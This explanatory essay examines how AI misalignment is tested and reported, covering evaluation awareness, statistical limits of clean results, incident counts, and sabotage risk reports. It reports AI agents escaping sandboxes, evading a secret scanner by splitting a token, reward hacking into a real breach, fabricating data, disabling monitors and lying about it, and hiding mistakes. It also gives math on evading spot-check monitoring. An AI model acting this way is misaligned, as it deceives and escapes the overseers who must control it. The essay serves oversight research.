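The design is clever because it needs no access to the model's motives. The tasks are otherwise matched, so the framing is the obvious explanation for the difference. But the design doesn't show why the framing matters. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that Astra was being strategic, and thinks it may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. That is plausible, since safety research often involves asking a model to deceive or misbehave. The practical damage is the same either way, but the two explanations predict very different behavior from Astra elsewhere.

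### No agreed list

People who test for misalignment must decide what to look for, because they have no ready list of forbidden requests, and their choices differ. Huang and colleagues look for five bad motives: excessive curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, a preference for AI interests over human ones, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety. OpenAI's list for GPT-6.2 consists mostly of bad conduct at work, such as exceeding permissions or misleading users. A model with a strong preference for AI interests could do well on OpenAI's tests if none of them gave it a chance to show that preference.

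Without an agreed list, it is hard to say what an overall alignment score would mean. Transformer reported that OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects that figures on everyday tasks cannot support general conclusions about alignment, and that a company that means "better on the evals" should write that. The objection seems right and applies equally to refusal rates.

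### Failures that rarely happen

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of reasonable size. Suppose that testers run 3,000 independent trials, an invented number, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^3000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

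A failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable when the failure is not mentioning an obstacle. But at that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day. Showing that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a million tasks would take about three million trials without one.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the model will face. Three thousand runs of 30 scenarios contain much less information than 3,000 different scenarios. If each of the 297 sabotage scenarios counts as one independent trial, finding no sabotage puts the rate below about 1%. Running each scenario a hundred times would measure the rate in those scenarios more precisely but wouldn't cover any new ones.

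Failures that occur only under unusual conditions are even harder to detect. A model that misbehaves only when it learns that the company is about to shut it down will pass every trial that doesn't include that threat. UK AISI included threats to the model's continued operation for this sort of reason, but testers can include only the conditions they think of. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

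OpenAI's auditor agents partly address this problem, because they search for the conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. However, this search doesn't provide an estimate of the rate. The auditors choose each attempt in response to the last, so their failed attempts aren't a random sample and can't be used in the formula above.

### When the model recognises the test

A third problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than they do elsewhere. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model the speaker's team had seen spontaneously remark that it might be in a test, which it did in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases.

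Later figures are much higher. OpenAI tracks "metagaming", which includes a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded or rewarded. In OpenAI's paper on simulated deployment, GPT-5.2 did this in 62 to 76% of samples from alignment tests but in only 0.12% of production traffic. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

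Models may behave better when they think they are being watched. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The study asked 20 models from 13 families of developers to make judgements about going to war, and added one sentence announcing a test of alignment. All 20 became less willing to start a war. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. A hint about which answer the questioner wanted was enough to cause these changes, without any hidden aim on the models' part.

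A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of awareness. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt, so the test overstates the danger. A model that realises its alignment is being tested may hold back, which makes it look safer than it is. Most of the models in that investigation wondered in a majority of runs whether the internet services they reached were simulated. They often wrote at one point that a service was real and at another that it wasn't, so testers can't simply sort the runs by whether the model believed the scenario.

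*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) also raises the possibility that models sometimes act misaligned because they think researchers want to see it. Even when the model was told it was in real use, the estimated probability that it was in a test remained between 15% and 55%. Text written in the style of an AI researcher increased that probability further.

In a study published on 3 November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that someone was evaluating them in 57 to 84% of cases in the test and 5 to 24% in real use.

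The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that makes the second guess may ignore a genuine warning because it has good reason to think the warning is a trick.

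OpenAI adds that models with better scores on this test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them. But it gave a very inaccurate estimate of how often a model ignores real warnings. The size of the error also varied by 27 points between models, so a narrow lead in the test might not hold in real use. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the tests to real sessions only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

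The error in these tests can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, and it depends on the model's guess about the purpose of the test, so companies can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. Some evaluators have stopped drawing conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said of its results for Astra that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer.

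UK AISI reports that all four models in its sabotage test could reliably tell its scenarios from real deployment data when asked. The absence of sabotage is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of scenarios, although the result doesn't prove that the models were making this distinction while they worked.

Researchers are trying to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, but thinks its models may still recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly, which can make it behave more as it would in deployment. Simulated deployment has come closest to matching real use, with rates of metagaming far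 nearer to those in production than to those in traditional tests. But newer models may recognise test scenarios that earlier ones did not, and OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

### Planted faults and the value of a clean result

To judge how much to trust a clean result, testers need to know the detection rate, which is the probability that a test reveals a fault when there is one. They can estimate this by planting a fault in a model and having auditors look for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* summarises the company's first major trial of an alignment audit. Several independent methods revealed important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show, though the essay calls the circumstances relatively favourable. One method was dictionary learning, which breaks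 a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. Another was getting the model to write as a character other than its usual assistant.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the detection rate. Of 1,000 models, 50 (5%) have a hidden harmful aim. The test never raises a false alarm, so all 950 harmless models pass.

| Detection rate | Harmful models caught | Harmful models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is harmful |
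|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 5 out of 955, or about 0.5% |
| 30% | 15 | 35 | 35 out of 985, or about 3.6% |

A clean result on the better test cuts the estimated risk to about a tenth. The company learns very little from a clean result on the worse test, although it can still make the same claim, that it tested the model and found no harmful aim. The starting estimate matters too. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that the model has a hidden aim should still put the chance at about 9% after the model passes the better test and 41% after it passes the worse one.

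Anthropic's essay accepts that no single method is reliable enough and proposes using many at once. It argues that half a dozen good ones should be enough to catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in early systems with roughly human-level abilities. If six tests each caught 30% of harmful models and failed independently, together they would catch about 88%, and a clean result on all six would reduce the 5% to about 0.6%. But a model that recognises tests could behave well in several of them for the same reason, in which case their failures would not be independent. Methods that examine the model's internal activity are valuable partly because they rely less on its behaviour.

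Planted faults can't fully establish the detection rate either, because auditors may be good at finding faults their colleagues know how to create but poor at finding those that arise by accident in training. The essay proposes that a red team with full knowledge of the company's tests try to build a misaligned model that passes all of them. Success would show that the tests are inadequate, but according to the essay, failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

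Anthropic also argues that thorough testing might have caught essentially every naturally misaligned model researchers have seen. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers would not have seen a misaligned model that escaped every test. OpenAI wrote that if Astra covertly underperformed on purpose, the company "would likely be unable to catch it."

Repeated testing can also lower the detection rate. If a company finds a fault, retrains the model and tests it again until it passes, the final model may have no fault, or it may have one that the tests miss. Anthropic's essay suggests that a company with excellent versions of all the methods the essay proposes might repeat this cycle thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three methods, a handful of rounds might make them unreliable.

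### Which failures have usable rates

Companies can now measure how often a model commits ordinary misconduct at work, such as ignoring a warning, taking a destructive action or hiding an obstacle, and compare the rates with those of the previous model. OpenAI reported, for example, that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when describing their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That is a fair warning about trends over several generations, but the worse reporting of obstacles is still real. Companies can learn more than how models rank if they also check their tests against production, as OpenAI did with simulated conversations.

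The figures for sabotage and loss of control support comparisons between models within the tested scenarios. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage more often than Opus 4.7, and Huang and colleagues found which models failed more often in their simulations. Neither group can infer from its results how likely such events are outside the tests.

Developers have no usable estimate of how often a model has a lasting hidden aim, or fails under conditions nobody has thought to test. To get one, they would need to know how often their tests catch such faults when they arise naturally in models that may recognise the test. Testing with faults planted on purpose is at best a rough substitute. Some misalignment can be measured, contrary to what the critics claim, but they are right about the part that would matter most in a catastrophe.

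Apollo's work inside OpenAI may improve on this. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The fourth claim concerns the detection rate, and Apollo will have access to training checkpoints, monitoring systems and unreleased models to assess it.

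## What internal use and deployment have revealed

Some failures appear only when people give a model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and that misbehaved during limited use inside the company. OpenAI says its existing tests had not caught these failures.

In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated computer it was running on, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point.

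In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model was using an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It told the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

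OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

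OpenAI then restored limited access. It had stopped using a model because of misalignment before any public outcry, which counts against the critics. But the tests it relied on before giving staff access had missed the problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. On the same day, its investigators connected suspicious activity on its own systems to the break-in at Hugging Face.

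The agents responsible were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which they had to exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for one another on an internal server, used that server to get online, and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody knew about. Its monitors that read models' chains of thought covered most of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its training runs, but not this evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

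The agents were also running without many of the safeguards that customers' models have. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A safety claim about a released product may therefore be weak evidence of how safe the same model is in the company's own research systems.

One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, when agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant those signs were.

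METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. In their reasoning, the motive they gave most often was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Within hours they had found a way to cheat, but they thought the scorer would reject answers obtained that way, when in fact OpenAI's version didn't check.

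The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to Greenblatt, although they did try to hide their cheating from the scorer. The investigation focused almost entirely on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Its conclusions about motive assume that the agents' written reasoning is a fair guide to why they acted.

If that account is right, reward hacking, a common fault, was enough to cause a serious breach, even without a lasting hostile aim. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of cheating, which became more frequent during a run that contributed to the main model. The model could have correctly passed a test for hidden aims and still done what it did, leaving the company unprepared.

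### Reporting misalignment

OpenAI did not disclose every such episode itself. In early September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not made the episode public and promised rules for disclosing misalignment.

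OpenAI published those rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to publish it. They can publish before the company has fully solved the problem, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, go to a separate "Large Investigation" track. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have gone to that track.

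In one of the six reports, a user asked a model for earnings figures. The model found access keys left exposed online and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. Another model already had the right answer to a question about lakes, but the user wanted a citation, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet to cite it.

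OpenAI found some of these cases long after they happened. It discovered the lake case on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same case to October 2025. A count of known incidents would therefore have omitted it for about seven months.

The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. Fortune (2026) reported doubts among safety researchers about such an arrangement even before the details came out. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that misalignment with no security breach or measurable harm does not fit cleanly into the EU's reporting categories, and that companies send the reports the EU does require to officials, not the public. The Decoder reports that METR wants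 companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

Publication continued in November, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. OpenAI could easily have kept quiet about this case to look safe, so the framework has produced information that outsiders probably wouldn't otherwise have.

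### Why a count is not a rate

OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often misalignment happens. Ten days later, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

The figure of tens of thousands of incidents came from unnamed sources. It included both failed and successful attempts, and some of the incidents came from tests meant to make models misbehave. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Mills also notes that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempts. The high count could therefore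 mean that models misbehave often in ordinary work, or that companies test them extensively.

To turn a count of failures into a failure rate, one needs to know how many tasks the models carried out, what share of them the company monitored, and what share of the failures in the monitored tasks it noticed. The following figures are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out | 10 million | 1 million |
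| Share of tasks monitored | 90% | 20% |
| Share of failures noticed in monitored tasks | 80% | 25% |
| Incidents counted | 720 | 100 |
| Estimated failures | 720 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) = 1,000 | 100 ÷ (0.2 × 0.25) = 2,000 |
| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |

Company A reports seven times as many incidents, but company B's models fail 20 times as often. If B doubled the share of tasks it monitors, its incident count would rise to about 200 even if its models stayed the same. Judging companies by these counts would therefore penalize B for monitoring more.

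The calculation assumes that models fail as often in unmonitored tasks as in monitored ones. It could therefore understate failures at OpenAI, where the worst known incident happened in an evaluation that the monitors did not cover, and overstate them at a company that monitors its riskiest work first.

Companies can count tasks and monitored sessions, but it is harder to measure what share of failures they notice. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviews tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents OpenAI uses internally. According to thezvi, in most of the sessions where GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

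Agents have also interfered with monitoring. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* describes how GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring feature from a user's code and then denied it. GPT-6.1 Sol treated an old instruction not to send Slack messages as covering automatic security alerts, and silenced them. Failures like these reduce the number of other failures that are detected.

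The people affected can't be relied on to notice either. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July and found that its models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. Customers do notice some kinds of damage. An AI-written entry in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases, a risk OpenAI had warned about. A user is much less likely to notice an invented earnings figure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having a model look for signs of trouble in users' responses, but this would miss problems that users never suspect.

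A few published incident counts include the total number of test runs. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, or about one per 47,000 runs. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 runs with models from both companies, or up to 16% of runs. The rates differ by a factor of thousands, but Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations while UK AISI counted a much broader range of conduct, so the comparison is almost no help in judging which tests were more dangerous.

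One of OpenAI's six reports provides the most useful comparison. It describes how, in training, some models wrote notes telling themselves to hide mistakes or misconduct when they continued a task. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the rates as 2.15% of monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, a nearly eightfold fall in one defined behaviour. Some of the fall may be due to the monitor detecting less, because OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

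### Counting misuse in the field

Field evidence on misuse has the same weakness. Companies publish reports on accounts they have banned and operations they have disrupted, but they don't know how many attackers they missed. If bans double, there may be twice as many attackers, or the company may have become better at finding them. One attacker may also hold many accounts, and an attacker who loses them all may move to another company's model.

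AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* includes cases in which OpenAI reportedly identified people using its models for disinformation against Chinese dissidents and for propaganda in Latin America. It also includes a 2024 case in which attackers allegedly used stolen credentials to run models, including Claude, at the victims' expense. They reportedly sold access to others and developed ways to avoid detection and logging. A ban in this case would be hard to count properly because the account belonged to the victim.

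These cases also provide little evidence about whether a filter would stop someone making a biological weapon. Propaganda is common and people publish it, while anyone working on a weapon would hide it. The block rate was 99.7% in Anthropic's tests, but nobody can measure the rate in real use because nobody has a list of the real attempts.

In some ways misalignment is easier to study in real use than misuse is. OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed records of their own evaluations and found incidents they had missed. They knew what task each agent had and could see that breaking into another company was not part of it. When a customer asks about a virus, the company may not be able to tell whether the person is a student or a terrorist, even after rereading the conversation. The critics' claim that misuse is easier to measure holds up much better for tests of safeguards than for evidence from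 real use.

### The pauses and the shelved release

In 2026, evidence of misalignment stopped companies from training or releasing some models, though there were usually other reasons too. That evidence would not have stopped them if they had relied only on what they can measure about misuse.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

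Some of this supports the critics. OpenAI's framework already committed it to pausing when a model reached this measurable threshold. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But a hacking threshold alone would not explain why OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. If the model had only been good at hacking, the obvious response would have been tighter security and fewer internet connections.

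Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier.

The September pause had a clearer connection to misalignment. On 20 September a research model in training got round network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI's monitoring, introduced in August, raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

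OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards and better alignment, but it did not specify a test result or failure rate that would justify resuming. That same week, it had confirmed that its agents had accessed US government websites, and the Australian prime minister had revealed a breach of a government health statistics portal, so it was also under heavy outside pressure.

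The shelved release is the best evidence against the critics. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model, to the public in October because, in internal alignment tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. No filter against misuse would have fixed that, and OpenAI acted without waiting for the model to cause a public incident.

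It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have made the same decision a year earlier. It was willing to act on misalignment before the summer's scandals, but only by restricting the long-running model, which a limited group of staff were using. The bigger decisions, to stop training and to drop a release, all came after the Hugging Face incident. The incidents may have changed how much weight OpenAI gives to alignment tests, or they may have made a bad result too embarrassing to ignore. Either way, it is not yet clear whether a poor alignment result would stop a release when nobody outside the company was paying attention.

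In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite finding that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, thezvi reports. The company had evidently decided that this was acceptable and that GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour was not. Because OpenAI has not published a pass mark, outsiders can't check whether it held both models to the same standard.

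## Company risk reports and their outside reviews

A company that has not defined a passing standard for alignment can still explain why it thinks a model is safe. Anthropic (2025) did this for Claude Opus 4 in an October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

The report was practice, and no decision depended on it, because Opus 4 had not reached the level of ability at which Anthropic expected to need such an argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the post announcing the report, that the company's safety policy had until then come into force mainly because of serious misuse by people. That supports the critics' claim that companies concentrate on misuse, although it doesn't show how much work Anthropic did on each risk.

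### Nine ways to cause a catastrophe

Anthropic began by identifying nine pathways through which a misaligned Opus 4 could do damage. Four concern the development of AI. The model could do safety research badly in general, sabotage particular projects, hide backdoors in code for later models to use, or poison those models' training data. In three other pathways, it could leak the company's secrets, copy itself out and operate on its own, or keep an unauthorised copy running inside the company. In the last two, it could sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

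Most of the reassurance comes from three claims about Opus 4. Anthropic found that the model often makes clear errors on tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. It can't reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks, even when told to. And it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, though it may still misbehave in rare cases.

Part of the evidence for the first claim is that Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong and that it tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. A model that makes such mistakes would struggle to carry out a long secret plan.

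Anthropic ran three tests of the claim about hiding. In SHADE-Arena, the model has to do a harmless job while secretly doing a harmful one. Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the harmful job when its extended thinking was on, which made it much easier to catch than the older Sonnet 3.7. In another test, Opus 4 had to do machine learning research badly without a weaker model noticing. Its work was generally either obviously sabotaged or good enough to be useful.

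The remaining test measures strategy. The model has to commit a blatant act of sabotage rarely enough to escape spot-checks but often enough that it happens at least once. Suppose that it sabotages each of n actions with probability p, and that a reviewer checks each action with probability c and always recognises sabotage. The chance that the model sabotages something and nobody catches it is

(1 − pc)^n − (1 − p)^n

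In an invented example, a model takes 1,000 actions and a reviewer checks half of them. If the model sabotages 1% of its actions, it gets away with it less than 1% of the time. Its best rate is about 0.14%, which succeeds 25% of the time. If the reviewer checks only 1% of actions, the best rate succeeds more than 90% of the time, so the model's ability to choose well matters a great deal when few actions are checked. Opus 4 chose extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use, but did better when it could easily tell which work was monitored.

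Anthropic was not confident that these tests showed the model's best performance, and thought better prompts might improve the results noticeably. It also considered whether Opus 4 was pretending to be clumsy, but judged this very unlikely because it had trained the model hard to be reliable, and seeming unreliable would get the model less access, which would not help most schemes. To pretend, Opus 4 would also have had to recognize that it was being tested without revealing this in its written reasoning.

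The last point is weaker than it sounds, because all three tests monitored the model's reasoning in some form, and Anthropic acknowledges that its training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. Anthropic says it has moved away from such training in newer models.

### How small claims add up to "very low"

Anthropic says its verdict depends on the model's limited abilities, lack of consistent dangerous goals, and similarity to earlier models, and on some incomplete monitoring and security. Weakening any one of these could increase the risk substantially, so no single one can be counted on to be enough if the others fail.

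Anthropic could not agree on a precise probability because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough. This makes the combined risk hard to estimate. If "very low" meant a 0.1% chance for each of nine independent pathways, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 0.9%, but at 1% each it would be about 8.6%. Anthropic was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of company secrets, which it also considered the pathway furthest from a catastrophe.

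Sam Bowman, the report's first author, explained in a talk why Anthropic called it a risk report and not a safety case. In other industries, according to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the term implies rigorous methods based on decades of experience and statistics. AI safety does not have these yet. (The title of his talk uses the term anyway.)

His team had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that the company would notice and stop it if it tried. If the arguments were fully independent and each had a 10% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand.

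None of the arguments was strong enough. The argument that models are incapable of sabotage was already doubtful for simple sabotage, since Bowman says current models can "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. The argument about intentions almost worked, because he was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign aims, but he could not rule out that something in a particular conversation would make a model act out of character. The argument that sabotage would be caught in time fell short because neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the necessary systems in place.

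The team therefore defended a few dozen small claims and combined them differently in a couple of pages of argument for each pathway. This fits the evidence better, but a single small claim can support several conclusions. Bowman mentions a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, which turned out to matter for two or three pathways. If the team had missed it, its conclusions about all of those pathways would have been wrong in the same way.

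Finding such problems may be the most useful part of the exercise. Most of the work was finding out, by asking people, who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The exercise took about six months and conversations with hundreds of people. The report came out five months after customers began using Opus 4 in May, too late to help the company decide whether to release the model.

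### What METR could check

Anthropic asked two groups to review the report. Its own stress-testing team, which had access to the same information, disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR, which had no financial relationship with the company, disputed some details but also agreed with the conclusion.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft and let the reviewers ask many parts of the company for information. METR still had to accept many of Anthropic's statements in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. METR's agreement with the report's conclusion is good evidence that the conclusion follows from what Anthropic told METR, but weaker evidence that Anthropic knew everything it needed to know.

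METR has continued to review Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, then a revised version it received on 3 March. METR (2026) also published a review of the February risk report's section on automated research and later updated it. Readers therefore need to check which version of an argument the reviewers accepted. A company can revise an argument after criticism, much as it can retrain a filter after a jailbreak, but it is harder to tell whether the revision made the model safer or only made the text more careful.

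### A better-aligned model with a higher risk

By April 2026 Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it used heavily internally and offered to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the model as apparently the best-aligned the company had released, yet rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

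These judgements are compatible because Anthropic now divides the risk into two parts. A harmful act requires the model to attempt it and the attempt to succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

Anthropic doesn't give numbers for how likely a model is to attempt sabotage or to succeed if it tries. Suppose an older model had a 1% chance of attempting sabotage and a 5% chance of succeeding if it tried, for an overall risk of 0.05%. If its successor is half as likely to try but four times as likely to succeed, the risk doubles to 0.1%. A company could then truthfully report better results on every alignment test even though the risk had grown.

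The two parts also overlap. Anthropic uses its tests of how well the model can act covertly to estimate both whether the model would attempt sabotage and whether it would be caught, so if the tests are wrong, both estimates will be wrong. A capable model might also attempt sabotage only when it expects to succeed. Better security would then reduce both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it goes undetected, and a lapse in security would increase both.

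Much of the reassurance about Opus 4 came from its limited abilities. That support is weaker for Mythos Preview, which can do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. It also has the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered. The company reduced its list of pathways to harm from nine to six, partly because the limited release made harm through outside customers less likely.

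Anthropic still argues from its experience with earlier models. If one of them had consistently pursued a dangerous aim, the company would expect to have seen warning signs during months of use, because it believes those models could not have hidden such an aim. But it gives the argument less weight this time, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. The company also says the argument would fail if a model decided that it must not be caught and did nothing suspicious for months.

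The newer report has more evidence about training. Anthropic checked its training environments, the tasks a model practises on, for loopholes that would reward cheating. It found and fixed many, missed some, and did not measure how well the check worked. A separate search scored environments on whether gaining power or resources would help a model earn its reward. None scored highly, and people who read those with the top scores found nothing worrying. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the model's behaviour in a test, though power-seeking could still develop from training tasks that each look harmless.

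Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview would sometimes take misaligned actions to finish a difficult task, and that in rare cases earlier versions had covered up what they did. The company found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider these errors a significant danger with this model, but wrote that the same standard would not be good enough for more capable ones.

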